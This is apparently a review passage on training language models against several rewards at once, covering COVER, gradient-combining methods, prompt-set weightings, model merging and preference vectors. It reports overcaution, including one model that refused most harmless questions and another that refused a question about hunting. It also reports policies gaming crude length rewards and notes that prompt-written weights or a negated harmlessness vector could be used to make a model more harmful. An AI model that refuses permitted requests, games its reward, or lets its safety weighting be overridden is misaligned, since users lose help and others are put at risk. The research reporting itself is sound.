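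### COVER raises a weight when covariance is low

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, monitors the covariances during training and adjusts the weights of the sum:

1. After each update, calculate the covariance within each prompt between each reward and the strength with which the update pushed each response up or down.
2. Average over the batch and smooth the result over recent batches.
3. If a reward's smoothed covariance is below its target, raise that reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. Otherwise leave the weight alone.

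COVER never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total. It needs no additional rollouts and no separate gradient for each reward. Because its target is above zero, it can adjust the weights before the covariance turns negative. The results below are for the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH-500.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Response length |
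|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.507 | 0.358 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.517 | 0.351 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.517 | 0.389 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.537 | 0.435 | 189 |

At the highest target, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but it was 0.101 below its peak and 0.10 below the result of training on accuracy alone. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that when COVER protects one objective, another gets worse.

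Accuracy's covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and COVER helped only with targets above that range. The covariance never reached those targets, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step instead of adjusting it up and down to hold the covariance at the target. A fixed heavy weight on accuracy might work as well, but the paper tests fixed weights only on IFEval. On that benchmark, fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave higher helpfulness than COVER (0.764 against 0.729) but lower instruction-following (0.676 against 0.714).

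COVER works best on gradual declines. In programming, it cut the fall in tasks solved from 0.141 to 0.090. In summarisation, where summaries shrank to about four tokens, it made no difference. With GRPO, it did no better than equal weights on any of the three small models. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 gave a final value of 0.449, compared with 0.299 for equal weights, and a target of 0.20 gave 0.276. A developer would therefore have to tune the target for each model.

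### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Other methods calculate a separate gradient for each reward and merge the gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast an objective rises as that weight increases. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other's objective.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (3, 0) for accuracy and (−1, 1) for brevity. The inner product of the gradients is −3, so the two objectives conflict. The table shows the step each method would take and how fast each objective would change along it. The steps differ in length, so only the signs and the balance between the two columns can be compared across methods.

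| Method | Step | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 |
| Remove the conflicting parts, then add | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1 |
| Shortest weighted average (MGDA) | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Shortest weighted average after normalising (GAPO) | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.44 | +0.21 |

The second method subtracts from each gradient g_i the part that opposes the other:

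g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) · g_j.

*MCPDisCo* (2026) uses this projection to train tool-using agents on separate rewards for reasoning and actions. According to the paper, the projection does not guarantee steady improvement with finite step sizes and noisy gradient estimates. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) handles conflicts among gradients of preference losses, so it needs no reward models. It reports better trade-offs than similar methods on summarisation and safety.

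MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, finds the shortest vector among the weighted averages of the objectives' gradients. If that vector is zero, no small step can improve every objective, and the policy is called Pareto stationary. This is a weaker property than lying on the Pareto front, since a larger change might still improve every objective. If the vector is not zero, moving along it improves every objective, and those with a positive weight all improve at the same rate.

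Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, object to this equal rate. An objective that is already close to its best has a short gradient, which dominates the shortest average and holds the others back. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster. They trained Mistral-7B with PPO, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and measured the results with the same two models. These are the scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts:

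| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Fast RL (adjusts reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

GAPO improved on MGDA mainly in harmlessness. Safe RLHF was at a disadvantage because the base model already met the method's cost limit on average, so the limit gave little incentive to improve harmlessness further. The table has no run with a fixed weighted sum, but in a separate comparison at four weightings, a variant of GAPO usually did better than the fixed sum when the weights were fairly even and slightly worse when they strongly favoured one goal. Li and colleagues tested only one base model.

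Storing a full gradient for every objective takes too much memory in a large model, so GAPO uses only the gradients of the last layer. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) found that conflicts between languages concentrate in a few layers. If conflicts between rewards do too, the last layer's gradients may not show them. The paper also describes an engineering problem with models spread over many processors, where each processor must hold its entire gradient until the backward pass ends. Its method avoids this by resolving conflicts in small blocks.

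### PAMA's two sets of results

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids separate gradients. It replaces MGDA's problem with a simpler one that involves only advantages. PAMA first sets every negative advantage to zero. The solution is then to use the smallest advantage across the objectives, which takes almost no time to find.

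Under this formula, a response affects the update only if it beats the baseline on every objective, and the policy never learns directly from bad responses. In the earlier example of four rollouts scored for correctness and length, no rollout beat the group average on both, so the formula would give no update.

He and Maghsudi used PAMA to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL to be funny and Llama 2 7B to be harmless, while also rewarding each model for longer responses. In all three experiments, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum and a version of MGDA that needs less compute. But these rewards may not conflict much, since a review, for example, can easily be both long and positive.

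In Lu and Jiang's comparison, PAMA failed to learn mathematics on the Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B base models. On IFEval, it collapsed into maximum-length responses that scored 0.969 for helpfulness and 0.068 for conciseness. The formula may explain the failure in mathematics, though neither paper tests this. The Qwen2.5 base model starts with an accuracy of 0.02 and a clarity of 0.03, so very few responses could beat the baseline on accuracy, clarity and conciseness together.

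### Interference without conflicting gradients

Methods that repair conflicts between gradients can help only if the gradients conflict. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the rewards' gradients on three models and found that they were mostly compatible throughout training and became less related as it went on. All four gradient-level methods still lost at least 0.10 in accuracy on both Qwen2.5-1.5B models. MGDA lost 0.42 on the base version, the most of any method. This fits Li and colleagues' objection, since MGDA would favour clarity and conciseness once those scores were nearly perfect and their gradients were small.

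*ORPG* uses projection when gradients conflict, but it also adjusts gradients that agree. If one gradient is much longer than the other, it dominates their sum, so the method partly evens out their influence while keeping the length of the combined step the same. The trained model averaged 5.59 on helpfulness and 6.90 on harmlessness, compared with 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO. Most of the gain came from the rule for gradients that agree.

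In mathematics, the same method reached 66.7% accuracy with 2,554 tokens per response, compared with 60.7% and 1,568 tokens for GRPO. However, it compared lengths only among correct answers, and it protected the accuracy gradient whenever that conflicted with the length gradient. These two choices may explain the higher accuracy as much as gradient balancing does.

### Is the conflict real?

Two goals conflict on a prompt if no response can do well on both. Huang and colleagues rewrite prompts to avoid such conflicts. A score can also collapse because the reward leaves that goal out, as happened in the single-reward runs in GAPO's table, where each goal collapsed when the policy trained only on the other. These collapses do not prove that the goals are incompatible, since GAPO raised both scores well above the base model's. On Anthropic's test prompts, it also scored higher on helpfulness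 than the policy trained for helpfulness alone (12.56 against 9.44).

The optimiser is a likelier cause when another method does better with the same model and rewards. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak with equal weights but only 0.04 with COVER. The base model also matters, since most methods that failed on Qwen2.5 succeeded on Qwen3 with the same procedure. In Lu and Jiang's theory, training can stall if the model assigns little probability to the best response or if the effects of that response's tokens on the weights cancel out, but they could not measure the necessary quantities on real models. The condition for their guarantee against stalling is also hard to satisfy. For a 100-token response, the policy must assign that exact response a probability of more than one in six.

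Crude rewards can conflict even when the underlying goals do not. On IFEval, the helpfulness score was the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1, while the conciseness score rewarded responses shorter than the running average. Lu and Jiang chose simple rules to avoid the errors of language-model judges, and they cite evidence that much of the gain in learned helpfulness rewards comes from length. But their rule would give 150 words of nonsense the maximum helpfulness score. In the safety experiment, the harmlessness score came from a toxic-language classifier that gave the untrained model 0.999, so the experiment could hardly detect a conflict with safety.

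Even the two length rewards were compatible. MGDA and a related method, FAMO, both scored at least 0.998 on helpfulness and 0.959 on conciseness, which is possible if responses stay just above 150 words while the running average is higher. But instruction-following, which measures whether the response did what the user asked, started at about 0.50 and ended at 0.54 with MGDA and 0.49 with FAMO. Equal weights raised it to 0.69.

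## Can one trained model serve several trade-offs?

When two scores really conflict, a developer who trains on one set of weights chooses the balance between them for every user, even though a programmer may want two lines of code and a student a page of explanation. Training a separate policy for each balance takes a lot of compute. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) spent 102 GPU hours training a 7-billion-parameter model eleven times, once for each of eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. Training a single policy that accepts any weighting took them 9 hours.

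One model can serve several trade-offs because the reward vector keeps the scores separate until the trainer combines them, so different rollouts can use different reward weights. Developers can put these weights in the prompt, or train one model per reward dimension and then combine the models' parameters.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

For each rollout, the trainer draws a set of weights, writes them into the prompt, samples a response and uses the same weights to combine the response's scores. On the original scale of the locked-door example, the lock-picking lesson earns 2 when all the weight is on helpfulness and −1 when it is all on harmlessness. The policy can therefore learn to give the lesson in the first case and refuse in the second.

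An earlier method, SteerLM (2023), wrote target scores into the prompt instead. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, objected that a user could request an impossible combination, such as a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in almost no words, and get an unpredictable response. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, uses weights whose squares add to 1. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, a response that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity gets a reward of 20, while a shorter one that scores 60 and 30 gets 30. With all the weight on helpfulness, the longer response gets the higher reward, 70 against 60.

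Each round of training drew five sets of weights per prompt, sampled 16 responses for each set and kept the best. Mistral-7B was then fine-tuned on those responses, with the weights in the system prompt. There were four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. The reward model that had selected the responses scored the resulting model higher on both dimensions than SteerLM and a DPO-trained model. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, it was only competitive with the DPO model.

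In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train online with PPO. Their method, MOC, adds a penalty to the weighted sum when the rescaled average rewards are too far from the requested weights. MOC balances the two terms with MGDA's shortest-average rule, using advantages instead of full gradients to save computation. The team trained Llama-2-7B on eleven weightings with one A6000 GPU. They give no training time but say the method takes resources comparable to training on a single reward.

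The table compares MOC with three alternatives. Rewards-in-Context, like SteerLM, puts target scores in the prompt. Hypervolume is the area of the score graph that a method's outcomes dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. Rank correlation is 1 if the outcomes are in the same order as the requested weights.

| Method | Models trained | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Mean rank correlation |
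|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1 | 14.2 | 10.2 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 0.85 |
| One policy per weighting | 5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups (merging) | 2 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 0.98 |

MOC's advantage is that it reaches higher scores, but two of the alternatives order their outcomes about as well. The comparison with separate policies is uneven because eleven outcomes can cover more area than five. The reward models used in training also produced the test scores.

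MOC's penalty can set targets below the scores of an average response. The rescaling gives an average response a score of 1 on every dimension, so requesting weights of 0.5 and 0.5 sets a target one standard deviation below average on both. This may be why training on the penalty alone produced a hypervolume of only 1.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. But the penalty helped when combined with the weighted sum, since removing it lowered hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3 and rank correlation from 0.96 to 0.56.

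### Which weights should training use?

Lee and colleagues write the weights as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They found that drawing mostly balanced weights during training worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but left the policy with a narrow range of outcomes for humour and helpfulness. Drawing weights near the extremes restored the range.

During training, MAESTRO draws more often from the weightings on which the current policy scores worst. But a policy can score low on a weighting even when it has no room to improve. In the locked-door example, the best achievable penalised score is lower for harmlessness alone than for helpfulness alone, so MAESTRO would train more on harmlessness even if the policy were already optimal.

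On two assistant datasets, MAESTRO matched or beat separately trained policies. It used 9 GPU hours, compared with 18.5 for Rewarded Soups. Lee and colleagues also rescored the responses with reward models they had not used in training, and the best methods ranked in the same order. This is better evidence than MOC's scores provide.

### Merging separately trained models

Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one model per dimension from a common starting point and then averages their parameters. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, write the merged model as

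θ = Σ λ_i · θ_i,

where θ_i is the list of parameters of the model trained on reward i, and the coefficients λ_i add up to 1. The simplest choice is to set each coefficient to the requested weight. Changing the balance then requires only a new average.

The closed-form optimum helps explain when merging should work. If p_1 and p_2 are the optimal policies for two rewards, then

p_1^w · p_2^(1−w) ∝ p_base · exp((w · r_1 + (1 − w) · r_2)/beta),

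which is the optimal policy for the weighted sum. For the three locked-door responses, the helpfulness policy has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the harmlessness policy has 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Combining them with equal weights gives 1/3 each, as it should. Multi-Objective Decoding approximates this rule one token at a time, but it has to run every model for every token. Rewarded Soups runs only one merged model, but averaging parameters need not average the logarithms of the probabilities.

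*Merge and Guide* (2025) analyses the error with a simple model in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own expert:

r_i(θ) = r_i(θ_i) − k_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖².

Suppose k is 4 for the first reward and 1 for the second. With equal weights on the rewards, the best merged model is 80% expert 1 and 20% expert 2, because moving away from expert 1 loses more reward. Rewarded Soups would use 50% of each. Another method, Bone Soup, trains its experts on mixed rewards, for example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for one expert and the reverse for the other. Merging those two equally is equivalent to using 77% of the original expert 1 and 23% of the original expert 2, which is much closer to the best mix.

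Experts that have moved far apart are also harder to merge, so Ghari and colleagues merge repeatedly during training and restart every expert from the merged model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to summarise Reddit posts, merging every 40 steps scored 0.485 on average, compared with 0.473 for Rewarded Soups and 0.453 for training on combined rewards. But this method needs the desired reward weights before training, so it loses much of merging's flexibility. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) instead makes the merging coefficients depend on both the prompt and the user's preferences.

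### Preference Vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, merge differences between models. Their paper appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use DPO to train four models from the same base: one on helpfulness comparisons, one on harmlessness comparisons, and two on the same comparisons with the winner and loser swapped.
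2. For each dimension, subtract the parameters of the model trained on swapped labels from those of the other. The result is that dimension's preference vector.
3. Add both vectors to the base model, each multiplied by a scale that the user can change.

The scales don't have to add up to 1, so a user can raise one without lowering the other. The default is 1 for both. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with helpfulness and harmlessness scored by the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF.

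| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Hours on eight H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 |
| Preference Vectors, trained with DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 |
| Preference Vectors, trained with PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% | – |

Human judges agreed with the first three rows on helpfulness, with Preference Vectors winning 78% of comparisons and Rewarded Soups 38%. On harmlessness, Rewarded Soups won 59% and Preference Vectors 52%. The last row suggests that much of the contrast comes from the training algorithm rather than the merging method. When trained with PPO, which Rewarded Soups also used, Preference Vectors scored highest on both dimensions but refused most harmless questions.

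Adding only the positive changes gave a harmlessness score of 1.27. Also subtracting the negative changes, which came from models trained on swapped labels, raised it to 3.25. But the subtraction also made the overall change larger. The positive and negative changes point in largely opposite directions, so if they are equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector about 1.85 times as long as either. Some of the gain might therefore have come from scaling up the positive changes.

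Adding a dimension requires two more DPO models but no retraining of the existing ones. The new dimension can still interfere with the others after merging. On a 3-billion-parameter model, adding a vector for psychologically supportive answers raised the supportiveness score from −1.92 to 6.49 but lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91.

### Training the parts together

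*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) combines the two mechanisms. Its method, LambdaMix, freezes the base model and gives each dimension an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The chosen weights set how strongly each adapter acts while the model writes a group of rollouts. The trainer then normalises the rewards as GDPO does and combines them using the same weights. The adapters thus learn from responses they produced together.

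The researchers compared LambdaMix with several methods, including their own GRPO version of MOC. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving LambdaMix's weights from one extreme to the other changed mean helpfulness by 1.93 and mean harmlessness by 1.98. Putting the weights in the prompt instead produced changes of only 0.30 and 0.38. LambdaMix and prompting each used 32,000 training responses, while five separately trained policies used 160,000 in total. At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both dimensions than any of those five policies.

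The weights must change both the adapters and the rewards during training. When they changed only one, neither score later moved by more than 0.18. On Olmo 3 7B, however, LambdaMix had a lower hypervolume than a method that chooses between separately trained adapters.

### Does the delivered balance match the request?

As the locked-door example showed, even a perfectly trained policy may not respond evenly to changes in its reward weights. Asking for 70% helpfulness therefore doesn't specify a particular level of helpfulness, and most tests check only whether scores move in the right direction.

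Rank correlation doesn't show how far the scores move when the weights change. A model whose helpfulness rises by 0.01 at each setting gets a perfect correlation, although no user would notice the change. Hypervolume can also be high when the scores barely move. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests, adapters trained only at equal weights had a higher hypervolume than the model with weights in its prompt (0.82 against 0.78), but changing the adapters' weights barely affected the scores.

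In one mathematics test, LambdaMix's results followed the order of the weights and covered a wide range. As the weight on accuracy increased, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and its compliance with formatting instructions fell from 98% to 75%, with no reversals. On another task, rewriting comments to hide personal details, five weightings gave identical average scores.

Averages can also hide reversals in individual responses. When LambdaMix was asked about manipulation in marketing, its harmlessness score fell from 10.6 with no weight on helpfulness to 5.8 at equal weights, then rose to 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. More dimensions also make control harder. MOC's mean rank correlation was only 0.66 when He and colleagues trained it on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together.

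Stating the desired balance in a prompt takes less compute than training a model to follow it, but it is less precise. *MATO* (2026) found that prompting alone produced strong overall scores but poorly spread trade-offs. Trained methods usually scored lower, but their trade-offs were more evenly spread.

### Weights and goals not seen in training

He and colleagues tested MOC on four random sets of weights that were not used in training. The outcomes kept the right order in every set. Training had included both extremes, so each new set fell between weightings on which the policy had already been trained. The test does not cover weights outside that range, such as the negative weights that Directional Preference Alignment uses for verbosity.

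As a harder test, Lee and colleagues trained a policy on one pair of goals, then requested another pair by changing only the instruction. The policy covered four to five times the range that the base model did with the same instructions. It had evidently learned something general about following percentages, although both pairs included helpfulness.

### Who should set the weights?

Most of these papers assume that users will set the weights. That is reasonable for length or humour, where the user bears the consequences of a bad choice, but a user who turns down harmlessness may put other people at risk. Karouzos and Aletras warn about this and recommend that developers test the available settings before deployment and restrict them where needed.

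A deployer could set a minimum harmlessness weight, such as 0.3, but this does not guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness, as the marketing example shows. A very high weight can also cause needless refusals. With all the weight on harmlessness, MAESTRO refused to say which animals people can hunt for fun. At equal weights, it listed several and advised the user to check local laws and licences.

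A fixed minimum on the harmlessness score, of the kind used in constrained training, suits this purpose better. The deployer could let users choose between brevity and detail, then use stored reward vectors to calculate the harmlessness weight needed to meet the minimum for each choice. The minimum would still apply only to the average response, so the most dangerous requests would need a separate check on each answer.

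The mechanism also affects who can change the setting. If the weights are text in the prompt, a user might override them by typing different ones. The deployer's software sets adapter and merging weights, so someone who can only send messages can't change them. But anyone who has the model's parameters and its preference vectors can apply the harmlessness vector with a negative scale, which Liang and colleagues found makes the model more harmful.
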